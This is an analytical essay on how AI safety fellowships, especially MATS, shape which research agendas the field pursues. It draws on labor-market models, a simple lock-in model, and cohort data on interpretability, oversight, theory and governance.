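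Former fellows also bring in agendas that their mentors might never have started. Timaeus, for example, applies singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how systems learn, to AI safety. One respondent to the 2024 survey had organized two conferences on the theory and alignment, and said they probably wouldn't have happened in any form without MATS. Several others had started research organizations to pursue a specific agenda. Another respondent was doing research, building a team and mentoring, all to break neural networks into understandable parts. This person hoped that success would allow research on agent foundations to start properly, so even a committed interpretability researcher may be working toward a different agenda.

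Whether founders add variety depends a lot on whose advice they take. In the discussion of Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders*, one commenter argued that people should found organizations to work on problems everyone else neglects, but feared that incubators and feedback from insiders would instead produce a fifth evaluations company or a fourth interpretability lab. Another commenter pointed out that AI safety nonprofits have no customers to tell them when they are wrong. They hear mainly from funders, AI companies, and a San Francisco Bay Area social scene that, according to this commenter, gets much of its sense of prestige from those companies. If so, the new organizations most likely to survive are those whose agendas established people already like.

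### Too many researchers, too few founders

Christopher Clay, who compiled the data on people attending several fellowships, has argued that the pipeline produces too many researchers compared with other kinds of workers. He knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety. Only three were for people who didn't want to do research, and none of those accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet the leaders he spoke to mostly agreed that the field needed researchers less than it needed people for other roles, such as policy, advocacy and running organizations.

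Clay thinks this happens partly because research fellowships keep people in the field. Someone who is better than 94% of people at research might miss out on a fellowship and leave, even if she would have been better than 99% at advocacy. The people who get in sometimes move to policy or management later, where they use what may be their second-best skill. Employers also take a research fellowship as a sign of commitment to AI safety, which gives former fellows an advantage over experienced managers from outside the field.

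A commenter with a lot of hiring experience disagreed about managers. The commenter would choose a former MATS fellow over a manager with a business degree, because an organization can teach a researcher to manage people but can't easily teach a manager enough technical knowledge to set priorities. This is a good reply for organizations that do technical research, but it applies much less to advocacy or government work. The people Teichman interviewed about governance thought that many technically strong candidates didn't understand how government works and could learn it only by working there. Clay had spent only about 30 hours on the question and claimed medium confidence at most, but the interviews support him on governance.

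In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd made the related argument that people who might have built organizations become researchers instead because research brings more status and pay, and better access to offices and advisers. He wrote that applications to mentor at MATS were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, while the number of researchers in the field was growing by a factor of 1.25. If both rates held for four years, there would be about five times as many mentor applications but only 2.4 times as many researchers. Kidd took such figures to mean that the field needs more founders and training programs. They don't show a surplus of good mentors, because MATS rejects most people who apply to mentor. He also acknowledged that he had less evidence than he would like and a conflict of interest, since he founds and builds such programs.

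Oliver Habryka agreed that more people should found organizations but thought Kidd's arguments were weak. He thought the best founders had usually developed their own understanding of the problem, often by writing about it, and that this mattered more in AI safety than in business because no market corrects a charity's mistakes. He expected that young people encouraged to start something would mostly build training environments to sell to AI companies. Kidd answered that he knew of only two companies with roots in AI safety that did this, compared with about 150 organizations that he thought promoted safety. Habryka replied that selling training environments had only recently become profitable and that he expected many more such companies soon.

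Another commenter thought people should generally found organizations only after some years in the field, because founders constantly make hard judgments without a mentor. Someone asked whether anyone at Apollo had been highly experienced when it started. Apollo is only one case, and people remember the successes more than the failures. Still, a rule that founders need long experience could contribute to lock-in, because it would favor people from agendas old enough to provide that experience. Beginners would probably try a wider range of ideas and fail more often.

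The two proposals would mainly change which jobs people do. A field with more managers and founders could still work on the same few agendas, and a new advocacy group could campaign for whatever its founders learned in an introductory course. So neither proposal would do much by itself to help a researcher who wants to change agendas.

### What it costs scientists to change direction

Studies of other sciences give some idea of what researchers lose by changing direction. In *Nature* in 2025, Ryan Hill and his co-authors examined millions of scientific papers and patents and found that the further people moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had on average. For papers, they measured this distance by comparing the journals a researcher cited in a new paper with those the researcher had cited before. This "pivot penalty" appeared across fields and career stages and had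 grown over five decades. It also appeared when outside events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, pushed or drew researchers into new areas, so it isn't only due to struggling researchers switching topics.

One reviewer of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the paper didn't explore the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also suggested that delayed rewards could be another explanation for the pivot penalty. A researcher's first paper in a new area might get little attention even if her fifth gets a lot, and comparing single papers could miss this. The reviewer would also have preferred a measure based on fields rather than journals.

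*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (2022) measured the benefits of staying in one area by comparing biomedical researchers with themselves at different times. When a researcher's specialization rose by one standard deviation, each of their papers received about 25% more citations. The benefit was smaller for more experienced researchers, but specialization did not become harmful at any career stage in the data.

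This suggests that young researchers have the most to gain from sticking to a topic. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019) found a similar pattern. The most productive 10% of scientists switched topics less than average in roughly their first twelve years, but more later in their careers. However, the study suggests that some young scientists may switch often because their topics are dull or too hard. If so, their low output causes the switching, and the case for staying is weaker.

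Citations show what happens after people move, but not what it would take to persuade them. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated this from which scientists applied for targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In each competition, the NIH set aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumors in children, that was closer to some scientists' previous work than to others'. Myers compared who applied to which competitions, and for how much money, to infer how much funding it took to make up for a given change of direction.

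Myers's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to be willing to change their research by 30% on his measure, a size of change that is common in the data. An earlier version, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a change of one standard deviation, which Myers called qualitatively small, took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Similarity to past work mattered far more than the size of the grant. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as large an effect on whether scientists applied as being at the 80th percentile.

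Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of funding because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Those who won grants published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years, so the money redirected research only temporarily. The targeted grants may still have been worth the extra cost, because Myers found that they attracted more productive scientists.

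### How much of this applies to AI safety

The $4 million figure would be a poor estimate of what it costs to move an AI safety researcher. Myers studied biomedical scientists, who may run laboratories with specialized equipment and staff trained to use it. A MATS fellow's stipend and computing budget for the Winter 2027 program total about $43,000, roughly 1% of $4 million. People leave software jobs or pause doctorates for this, and 30% of respondents to the 2024 survey would have come without a stipend. They needed little persuading because they already wanted to work on AI safety. But the contrast suggests that directing people before they specialize is much cheaper than redirecting them later, which is a reason to care about what a first project teaches.

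Moving between empirical agendas should also be fairly easy. A control researcher and an interpretability researcher may use the same open models and programming tools, and both may analyze a model's written reasoning. Our engineer could probably become useful on an interpretability team within a few months. Agent foundations would take her longer, because she would need mathematics and philosophy that she didn't need to build her monitor, and governance would require government experience. If the steep effect of similarity that Myers found also holds in AI safety, programs will find it easy to move people between similar agendas and hard to move them to more distant ones.

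AI tools may make it easier to learn a new codebase, but probably not for everyone. Employers told Teichman that senior engineers get more out of these tools than junior ones, because they notice when AI-written code is badly designed. A researcher who moves to an unfamiliar agenda is in some ways a junior again, because she can produce an experiment quickly without knowing whether it was worth running.

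The pivot penalty is also hard to apply to AI safety, because citations depend on how many people work on a topic. Suppose a researcher leaves an agenda with 300 people for one with 15. Her papers will probably get fewer citations, but her work could be more valuable if the small agenda is badly neglected. Losing citations would still hurt her career if employers and funders look at them. In AI safety they seem to give more weight to references, which may be harder to replace. After two years in control, our engineer has several people who can vouch for her to another control team. An agent-foundations group might trust them about how hard she works, but it would have no good way to tell whether she can do the mathematics.

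## A simple model of delay, amplification and lock-in

How easily individual researchers can switch affects how quickly the whole field can change direction. Economists have modeled a related problem among engineers, who choose a degree years before they look for a job. These models explain how a profession can train too many people for a need that has passed.

### Shortages and gluts of engineers

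Richard Freeman gave the standard account in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). In his model, students choose a field based on current demand, which may have changed by the time they graduate. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates the idea with the founding of NASA in 1958. Demand for engineers jumps, and wages rise because training new engineers takes time. For about four years, employers complain of a shortage while high wages draw students into engineering. Then these students graduate together, wages fall, and people start talking about a glut. Enrollment drops, which leads to the next shortage.

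Suppose there are 1,000 engineers and the market would eventually settle at 1,200. High wages attract so many students that four years later there are 1,300. Low wages then cut the number to 1,150 four years after that, and after another four years it is 1,225. Each gap from 1,200 is half as large as the one before, but it takes twelve years to get within 25 engineers. On a supply and demand diagram, this path looks like a cobweb.

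Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, challenged the assumption that students look only at present conditions. In their model, students estimate what engineers will earn after graduation, so a large class already in school discourages others from enrolling. In the example, students would notice how many others were signing up, and the number of engineers would rise to about 1,200 with little overshoot. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an earlier version of this work, in which Ryoo and Rosen tried several assumptions about how students form expectations, including that they use future wages, past wages or only current wages. They concluded that students look ahead, so supply should swing less than in a cobweb model.

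Both theories predict that more students enroll when demand rises, so a strong response to demand doesn't show which is right. *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), a thesis at Virginia Tech, extended Freeman's model to 1986 and matched actual enrollment well, but Ryoo and Rosen also found that enrollment responds strongly to career prospects. A better test is whether students respond to conditions when they enroll or when they finish.

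Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, ran this test on biomedical PhD students in the United States. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress roughly doubled the NIH's budget. When scientists' relative wages rose by 1%, new enrollment rose by about 3.4% in the same year. Blume-Kohout and Clack found no sign that students responded to what wages or job growth would be six years after they enrolled. Many of the new PhDs entered the job market just as funding stalled. This supports Freeman only weakly, because the estimates rest on eight years of data and students may have tried to look ahead but failed to foresee the stall.

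Looking ahead is probably harder in AI safety than in engineering. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* explains the cobweb and suggests averaging a profession's earnings over many years instead of relying on current earnings. That is good advice for a future engineer, but someone choosing between control and agent foundations has only a few years of history to average and can't easily find out how many other people are training for the same agenda.

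A fellowship takes months, compared with four years for an engineering degree. According to the National Academy of Engineering, a market settles faster when people can adjust without lengthy training. If training time were all that mattered, swings in AI safety should be short.

But wages probably matter less in AI safety than the number of training places. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that each additional student place funded by the NIH was associated with about one additional new student in the same year. In AI safety, mentors' time limits the number of places, which removes part of the cobweb model's self-correction. In that model, a glut of engineers lowers wages and discourages the next class. A glut of control researchers also makes control jobs harder to get, but some of those researchers become mentors and create more places in control.

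### Mentors who train their own replacements

The model below follows a single agenda from one fellowship cohort to the next. It is an original illustration with invented parameters, not a published result.

Let m be the share of available mentors who work on the agenda, and f the share that current judgment favors. The share of new places that go to the agenda is a, which depends on how strongly programs rebalance:

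a = (1 − λ)m + λf

Here λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1. At 0, places follow the mentors. At 1, programs choose mentors and allocate places so that the cohort matches current judgment exactly.

Suppose that 60 of 100 available mentors work on an agenda, and leading researchers have just decided that 20 would be about right. The share of new fellows who go into the agenda is 60% with no rebalancing and 20% with full rebalancing. If λ is 0.3, the share is 0.7 × 60% plus 0.3 × 20%, or 48%.

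The mentors change too. In each cohort, people who trained in the mix a replace a fraction g of the mentors. The mentors already in place close a fraction s of their own gap to f by switching agendas. If s is 0.2 in the example, the gap is 40 mentors, so eight of the 60 move to other work. The gap between m and f in the next cohort is then the present gap multiplied by:

(1 − g)(1 − s) + g(1 − λ)

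The first part of this expression covers the mentors who stay, and the second covers those who replace the others.

If g is 0.1, ten of the 100 mentors leave in each cohort. With no switching and λ at 0.3, six of the ten departing mentors work on the agenda, as do an average of 4.8 of the ten replacements. The number of mentors on the agenda falls from 60 to 58.8, and the gap falls from 40 to 38.8, or 97% of its previous size, as the formula predicts.

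The table shows how long it takes to close half the gap for several values of s and λ. It assumes three cohorts a year, the schedule MATS moved to in 2026.

| Switching (s) | Rebalancing (λ) | Gap multiplied each cohort by | Cohorts to halve the gap | Years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | never | never |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 23 | 7.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 7 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.82 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
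| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 3 | 1.0 |

In the first row, lock-in is complete even though every mentor eventually leaves, because six of every ten departing mentors worked on the agenda and so do six of every ten replacements. This can happen without anyone being stubborn or unfair, as long as mentors teach what they know and programs give each mentor the same number of fellows.

Moderate rebalancing closes the gap slowly. If the judgment changed today and nobody switched, the gap would not halve until the middle of 2034. By then, most of the period in which 80,000 Hours thinks AGI is most likely to arrive would have passed.

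### Why switching matters most

The share of the gap that closes in each cohort is one minus the multiplier, which simplifies to (1 − g)s + gλ. When g is 0.1, this is 0.9s + 0.1λ, so a given increase in s raises the share nine times as much as the same increase in λ. This is because switching can affect the 90 mentors who stay, while rebalancing affects only the training of the ten who arrive. Full rebalancing on its own closes 10% of the gap per cohort, about the same as an s of 0.11 with no rebalancing.

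This result depends on low turnover among mentors, and the true rate is probably lower than 10% per cohort. Losing 10% three times a year means losing about 27% in a year, which is a lot for senior researchers. If 10% leave each year instead, the gap takes about 22 years to halve with λ at 0.3 and no switching. With s at 0.2, it still takes about one year, because switching doesn't depend on anyone leaving.

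An s of 0.2 may well be too high, though. It means that mentors close almost half of the gap within a year, even though some of them have staff, half-finished projects and a reputation in the old agenda. But even with s at 0.05, λ at 0.3 and the original turnover, the gap halves in about three years instead of 7.6. A realistic value also depends on the agendas, since moving between control and interpretability is much easier for a researcher than moving from either to governance.

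Rebalancing looks better if the concern is what newcomers study rather than what mentors work on, because it changes how places are allocated as soon as a program applies it. A program can therefore send fewer students to senior researchers on an agenda even if it can't persuade those researchers to switch. In the example, full rebalancing cuts the agenda's share of new fellows from 60% to 20% in the next cohort, while nearly 60% of mentors still work on it.

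A program can move fellows toward an agenda only as far as that agenda's mentors can take them. Suppose the change is in the opposite direction, toward an agenda that has 20 of the 100 mentors but should have 60% of a cohort of 120 fellows. Those 20 mentors would have to supervise 72 fellows, or 3.6 each, while the other 80 shared 48. Each of the 20 would have three times the average number, and some would refuse. The places would be much easier to fill if a few of the other 80 switched, so full rebalancing toward a small agenda also depends partly on mentors switching.

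### If the new judgment is mistaken

So far f has stood for a judgment worth following. Suppose instead that the right share for an agenda is 20%, and 20% of mentors work on it, but an exciting result persuades leading researchers that the share should be 60%. They realize their mistake after six cohorts, or two years. With 120 fellows in each cohort, 720 people enter the field in that time, and 144 of them would have gone into the agenda without the mistake.

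We first hold the mentors fixed at 20%, which is reasonable over two years if senior researchers don't switch and few of the new fellows have become mentors yet. With full rebalancing, 60% of each cohort goes into the agenda, for a total of 432 people, 288 of them because of the mistake. With λ at 0.3, the agenda gets 32% of places, and the mistake sends about 86 extra people. With no rebalancing, it sends none. Following expert opinion closely therefore protects a program against lock-in but exposes it to every error the experts make.

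The figure of 86 makes caution look better than it is, because it leaves out what happens after the mistake. If new mentors again replace old ones, with g at 0.1, λ at 0.3 and no switching, about 101 extra people enter the agenda during the six cohorts, since some of the mentors who arrive in that time trained in the new mix. When opinion returns to 20%, nearly 27% of mentors work on the agenda, and they continue to attract fellows. The excess starts at between five and six fellows per cohort and halves only every 23 cohorts, which adds another 187 people over all later cohorts.

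The total is 288 again because, in this model, any fixed values of s and λ that eventually close the gap produce the same total. A program that is slow to adopt a mistaken strategy is equally slow to drop it, so caution spreads the same number of extra people over decades.

Spreading them out still has some value, because most of the 187 would enter many years later and programs could notice the problem and respond before then. If programs moved to full rebalancing once the mistake was clear, no more extra fellows would follow the first 101. But they would have to react more strongly to the correction than to the original excitement, and at the time both look like the latest expert opinion.

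Switching has the same drawback. If s is 0.2 and λ is 0.3, about 167 extra people enter the agenda during the six cohorts, compared with 101 when nobody switches. Mentors who abandon an old agenda quickly will also join a mistaken one quickly. Senior researchers' willingness to switch is the best protection against lock-in only if they switch because of evidence, not because their colleagues have.

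### Training delay

The model assumes that a fellow can replace a mentor in the next cohort, which is far too fast. Fellows who take the extension at MATS finish more than a year after they apply, and most then need some years of research before they can supervise others well. QuantEcon's *Rosen Schooling Model*, a lecture based on Ryoo and Rosen's work, includes a similar lag for engineers, who enter the profession only after a fixed number of periods in school.

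Suppose a fellow takes three years, or nine cohorts, to become a mentor. For the first nine cohorts after a change of judgment, every new mentor has trained in the old mix. With full rebalancing and no switching, halving the gap takes 16 cohorts (more than five years) instead of seven. With s at 0.2 and λ at 0.3, it takes five cohorts instead of three. Delay therefore strengthens the case for switching, because existing mentors can switch without the three-year wait.

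Delay also brings back something like Freeman's cobweb. If the mistaken enthusiasm lasts for six cohorts and people take nine cohorts to become mentors, the first mentors trained during the enthusiasm start supervising a year after it has ended. They are ready to teach an agenda that leading researchers have already given up. The swings could become larger if programs set f according to which agendas seem short of people today, because this leaves out the people still in training.

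### Growth

A growing field can change its mix without waiting for anyone to leave. Suppose ten of 100 mentors leave and 20 join, for a total of 110. New people are then 18% of mentors, instead of the 10% they would be if only ten joined. With λ at 0.3 and no switching, the gap halves in about 12 cohorts instead of 23. With full rebalancing, it halves in three to four cohorts instead of seven.

This growth rate is about a third a year, somewhat faster than Kidd's 25% for the number of researchers. If programs don't rebalance and mentors don't switch, growth leaves the agenda's share the same, because the 20 who join have trained in the old mix. Recruiting mentors from outside the pipeline, such as cryptographers or statisticians who have had careers elsewhere, could shrink the gap even in the first row of the table, because they didn't train in that mix.

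Growth also makes mistakes more expensive. If cohorts double to 240 while opinion is wrong, the same error misdirects twice as many people.

### Differences in quality between agendas

In the model, only experts' judgment can make a good agenda grow faster than a bad one. Better research might still win eventually, because its fellows get better results and more of them become mentors. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, worked out when this would happen.

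In their model, scientists follow either a better or a worse theory. Senior scientists never switch, and trainees keep their adviser's theory. A senior scientist chosen at random decides whether each trainee gets a permanent job. If these decisions are unbiased, the better theory always wins in the end, however weak the evidence. But when the evidence is weak, the worse theory can win if senior scientists slightly favor trainees who share their own theory.

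Suppose that, on merit alone, 60% of candidates with the better theory would get jobs, and 50% of those with the worse one. With a bias of 20%, an evaluator who holds the worse theory accepts 60% of candidates on her own side instead of 50%, and rejects 48% of those on the other side instead of 40%. If she and her allies make nearly all the decisions, about 60% of candidates with the worse theory get jobs, compared with about 52% of those with the better one. Under Akerlof and Michaillat's formula, the better theory dies out if fewer than about 22% of senior scientists hold it at the start. With a bias of 10%, it wins from any starting share above zero.

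Their main result also holds when committees make the decisions and when scientists with the better theory train more students. So having several people decide, as MATS does, doesn't by itself remove the danger. The problem can also arise without bias. *The natural selection of bad science* describes how researchers who sincerely believe in poor methods can take jobs from others because those methods produce more positive results.

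AI safety seems vulnerable in one respect, since it is hard to test whether an agenda would prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Researchers can measure whether a monitor catches sabotage in an experiment, but the result is weaker evidence about a far more capable future system. Akerlof and Michaillat's other assumptions fit less well. Senior AI safety researchers do switch agendas, and MATS's acceptance rates for mentors gave no sign that its advisers favor their own agendas.

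Good evidence helps only if the people who make career decisions use it. Akerlof and Michaillat give the example of radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer. In 1961, a surgeon published matched statistics in which patients survived no longer after it than after much milder surgery. Radical mastectomy still made up 86% of breast cancer operations in the United States in 1968, and a large randomized trial didn't confirm the finding until 1981. Trainees became surgeons by showing they could perform the operation well, regardless of whether it worked better than the alternatives. A fellowship that judges people mainly by how well they carry out their mentor's kind of experiment takes a similar risk.

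## What successive cohorts show: interpretability, oversight and theory at MATS

In the model above, lock-in depends on how strongly a program rebalances and how readily its mentors switch agendas. MATS is the best program for studying both because it has described the research in several of its cohorts.

Suppose leading researchers decide that too many people work on some agenda. If MATS locks the field in, the agenda keeps its share of mentors and fellows. If MATS follows its mentors, the share falls only as fast as mentors move to other work. If MATS leads its mentors, the share falls faster, because the program turns away people who still want to teach the agenda.

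### Interpretability at its peak

The clearest test began in Winter 2023–24 with MATS's fifth cohort, which had 63 fellows. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 52% of the fellows' final presentations featured interpretability, enough to fill the first of the two days. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a model's internal computations what algorithms it has learned, featured in 37%. MATS staff thought this was too much, and planned to give evaluations, oversight and control a larger part of the next cohort.

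The concentration partly reflected demand. Interpretability was the most popular area among the 1,331 people who had applied as fellows and the 54 who had applied as mentors for the following cohorts.

Interpretability's share of the cohort also reflected how MATS divided places among mentors. Ryan Kidd put it at 44% of the cohort's research, or about 28 fellows. Neel Nanda supervised ten fellows, probably more than a third of that group. He chose the ten from 30 people he had trained in mechanistic interpretability for about a month. The other 20 were also introduced to the agenda, but no count of fellows includes them.

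Only seven of the 23 mentors whom Rocket and colleagues name (their summary counts 20) had taught at MATS before. A program can therefore have mostly new mentors and still concentrate on one agenda, if enough of them work on it.

### The figures by cohort

The table gives the available figures by research area. Except for the mentor counts, each figure is a percentage of whatever is listed in the second column. A dash means there is no figure.

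| Cohort | What is counted | Interpretability | Oversight and control | Evaluations | Governance | Agency | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | Mentors | – | – | – | – | 6 mentors | A commenter |
| Winter 2023–24 | Presentations | 52% | – | – | – | – | Rocket and colleagues |
| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research | 44% | 17% | 18% | – | – | Kidd |
| Summer 2024 | Fellows' research, as planned | 35% | 27% | 17% | – | – | Kidd |
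| Summer 2024 | Mentors | – | – | – | at least 4 of 40 | – | MATS |
| Winter 2024–25 | Mentors accepted | 18% | 29% | – | 16% | – | MATS |
| Winter 2024–25 | Fellows | 23% | – | – | 10% | – | MATS |
| Winter 2026 | Posters | 31% | 24% | 11% | 15% | 11% | MATS |

The table omits Summer 2025 because MATS doesn't break down that cohort's totals (98 fellows and 57 mentors) by area. The Winter 2026 percentages come from 54 posters, of which 17 were on interpretability, 13 on oversight and control, and 4 on security.

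These rows measure different things, and the differences are large enough to mislead. In Winter 2023–24, interpretability was 52% of presentations but 44% of fellows' research. That eight-point gap is almost as large as the cut MATS planned for the next cohort.

Posters are especially hard to compare with fellows, because 87 fellows produced the 54 posters in Winter 2026. If each interpretability poster had one fellow, 17 of the 87 fellows, or 20%, worked on interpretability. If each had two, 39% did. So interpretability's apparent recovery from 23% in Winter 2024–25 to 31% in Winter 2026 may have been a slight fall.

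The labels are also loose. MATS classified several projects on whether a model's written reasoning reveals its internal reasoning as interpretability, and others as oversight and control. Someone else sorting the posters could reasonably have moved a few either way.

### How far the rebalancing went

The fairest comparison uses Kidd's figures and the Winter 2024–25 figure for fellows. Interpretability fell from 44% of fellows' research to a planned 35% in the next cohort, and then to 23% of fellows in the following one, Winter 2024–25, when MATS says it "deliberately rebalanced" its research. The share nearly halved in a year, which is hard to reconcile with strong lock-in at the program itself.

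The number of people changed less steadily than the share because MATS was growing. It had about 90 fellows in Summer 2024, so 35% would have been about 32 people, up from about 28 the previous winter. The number then fell to about 18 in Winter 2024–25. For oversight and control, MATS planned to grow from about 11 fellows in Winter 2023–24 to about 24 in Summer 2024.

The change in Summer 2024 was less noticeable in the number of mentors than in the number of fellows. One mentor counted 11 of 39 mentors doing interpretability, compared with about 8 of 23 in the previous cohort, and thought the share might not have fallen by much. Nanda replied that the number of fellows was a much better measure of where MATS's resources went, since he alone had taken ten.

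Evaluations don't seem to have grown as much as MATS intended. Their planned share for Summer 2024 was one percentage point lower than their share the winter before. MATS accepted relatively many evaluations mentors in Winter 2024–25, but only six of the 54 posters a year later were in that category. Some of the other projects also tested models for bad behavior, so the low count may be another result of how projects were labeled.

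One commenter who had criticized the fifth cohort later gave MATS credit for the change, but wasn't sure what had caused it. The commenter remembered a third to a half of that cohort's projects being in mechanistic interpretability, which fits the other figures. The commenter had worried that strong engineers were going into the agenda without the skills to judge how useful it was, and were deferring to a particular set of senior researchers. The commenter thought the field would now be in a meaningfully worse state if this had continued.

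The harm the commenter describes is plausible, but nobody can check whether it occurred. If MATS had kept sending almost half of its fellows into mechanistic interpretability, some would have spent two years on methods that turned out to be disappointing. Others might have discovered sooner that the methods were disappointing, and fellows who stayed in interpretability did help to discover this.

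### When a mentor changes direction

These methods included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can ideally recognize as concepts. Fellows in both of MATS's 2024 cohorts worked on sparse autoencoders. The papers MATS lists for Summer 2024 include one by Nanda and two fellows that introduced a better way to train them, and another that proposed a way to measure their quality.

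By the next cohort, Nanda was supervising research on whether sparse autoencoders were worth using. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which he wrote with MATS fellow Joshua Engels and others, tested whether they help detect concepts in a model's internal activity under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabeled data. They sometimes helped on a single dataset, but adding them to simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. They had also looked promising for finding flaws in datasets, but simple methods turned out to work about as well.

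Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion. In March 2025, it published negative results, including that simpler methods were better than sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful requests, and said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. In December, it described a broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on practical problems where it could measure progress.

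Fellows' topics moved in the same direction. One paper from the Winter 2024–25 cohort, also with Nanda, tested models on "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. The models sometimes answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. This research studies written reasoning and doesn't require a sparse autoencoder.

A table of tracks would show almost none of this change, because Nanda was an interpretability mentor before and after it. The change is good evidence that a mentor can switch strategy quickly, even one with a large team, a public reputation and more former fellows than almost anyone. It also means that MATS fellows were trained in the current strategy and helped produce the evidence for changing it.

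But Nanda's case may be unusually favorable, because researchers could compare sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on the same task. Researchers in control or agent foundations have no equally quick test of their agendas, so they get less evidence that might change their minds.

Organizations that fellows start can also outlast a mentor's interest in a topic. MATS says a Summer 2024 fellow co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. Such an organization can adapt its tools to new methods, but it can't leave interpretability as easily as a fellow can switch projects.

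Some ideas from MATS have lasted because people still find them useful. In Winter 2023–24, fellows working with Alex Turner developed gradient routing, a way of training a model so that a particular capability stays in one part of it. MATS lists it among that cohort's papers. Fellows in the Winter 2026 cohort proposed using gradient routing to confine bad behavior and switch it off. From outside, this kind of reuse could look like either lock-in or progress.

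### The decline of theory

The strongest case against MATS is that theory shrank and hasn't recovered. In late 2025, a commenter counted six mentors who had worked on the basic principles of agency, including John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Nate Soares, in what the commenter thought was the third cohort, Winter 2022–23. The latest cohort listed five mentors under "agency", but the commenter counted only two after excluding two who worked on AI agents and one who worked on AI consciousness and welfare. MATS had far more mentors by then, so theory's share fell even further than its number of mentors, and its decline was steeper than interpretability's.

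The count depends on the definition of theory, and the Winter 2026 posters are a little more encouraging. Only six of the 54 were in the agency category, but at least some of those were clearly theoretical. One was about how an agent can get stuck distrusting its own past and future decisions. Another derived the minimum that a system must know about the world before anyone could guarantee its safety. Agent-foundations researchers want newcomers to ask questions like these.

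A MATS mentor at an earlier poster session thought that a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow investigations and that few were heading toward deep scientific work. The mentor acknowledged that deep work is hard to complete in three months. If so, the fellowship format explains part of the decline, and choosing more theorists as mentors wouldn't fully reverse it.

Kidd's explanation is that mentors and their agendas moved from theory to empirical work. Changes at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the best-known home of agent foundations, give this some support. Kidd named five researchers whose empirical work on agent foundations he would have liked to see continue there. MIRI turned to technical governance instead, and former MATS fellows were among those exploring it. MATS could hardly have kept drawing as many theorists from MIRI after that.

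But "mentors moved" could mean that the same people changed their research, as Nanda did, or that MATS replaced theorists with people who run experiments. Kidd's description covers both. One commenter blamed a streetlight effect, in which people look for answers where machine-learning experiments are easiest to run. That could influence mentors, the experts who rate mentors, and applicants without anyone at MATS deciding to cut theory.

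MATS has also helped small theoretical agendas survive. Kosoy, who returned to mentor in Winter 2023–24, reported that an earlier cohort had led to the hire of a researcher for her agenda. For an agenda with only a few people, one hire may matter more than ten do for interpretability. Losing four theory mentors could therefore do more damage than one would expect from their small share of a cohort.

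### Governance mentors who didn't come

MATS doesn't always get the mentors it wants, which makes slow change hard to interpret. In 2024, a commenter working in AI policy argued that MATS was shifting toward governance more slowly than the field. About two-thirds of ERA's fellows were going to work on governance or technical governance. When Kidd said that MATS fellows preferred to continue their technical research, the commenter answered that MATS had chosen mentors and fellows with those preferences.

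Kidd replied that MATS had been trying to recruit governance mentors. For Summer 2023, it approached seven governance and strategy researchers, and one was interested. It tried again the next winter with little success. For the two cohorts after that, it wrote to 25 people, asked them to tell their colleagues, and heard from seven more potential mentors. Four governance mentors had joined the Summer 2024 program by the time of the discussion. Kidd said that money didn't limit the number and that he would support more mentors if good candidates appeared.

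Both seem partly right. MATS can't appoint mentors who don't want to come, and other fellowships had already recruited many of the available people. But Kidd suspected that MATS's association with alignment research and the Berkeley social scene put some governance researchers off. If so, past choices still limited the program after its staff had changed their minds, because MATS had become known for technical research and technical researchers applied.

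### The new tracks of Autumn 2026

MATS has most recently changed the range of fields it covers. The autumn cohort is the first with tracks in biosecurity and in "founding and field-building". Of the eight streams that MATS describes for autumn, three are in biosecurity and only one, at the Alignment Research Center, is mainly theoretical. None is devoted to interpretability alone, although the center aims to explain mechanistically how neural networks behave, and the large Anthropic stream includes research on model internals.

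The eight streams are probably not the full list, so shares calculated from them would be unreliable, but the mentors' backgrounds are still informative. One biosecurity mentor advises on epidemiology, pandemic preparedness and US research policy, and tells fellows not to expect help with debugging code. Another runs an academic group and wants fellows to model which defenses against pandemics would be worth the cost. A third stream is about protective equipment and shelters. These mentors seem to have made their careers mostly outside AI safety. In the model, recruits like these can change a field's mix of agendas without anyone switching.

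The founding track looks more like MATS acting on its own staff's judgment. Kidd argued in late 2025 that AI safety undervalued founders, and MATS had a track for them within a year. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, though the experts who rate mentors may have agreed with him. Either way, MATS can open a new area quickly.

The call for applications to Winter 2027 suggests a further move in this direction. It features three tracks: founding and field-building, biosecurity, and policy and governance. It encourages policy professionals to apply, particularly those who know about national security, US-China relations or nuclear policy. As recently as January 2026, Kidd had seen no need to raise governance above about 10% of the program. MATS may have changed its mind since then, or it may be advertising these tracks because technical ones attract enough applicants without promotion.

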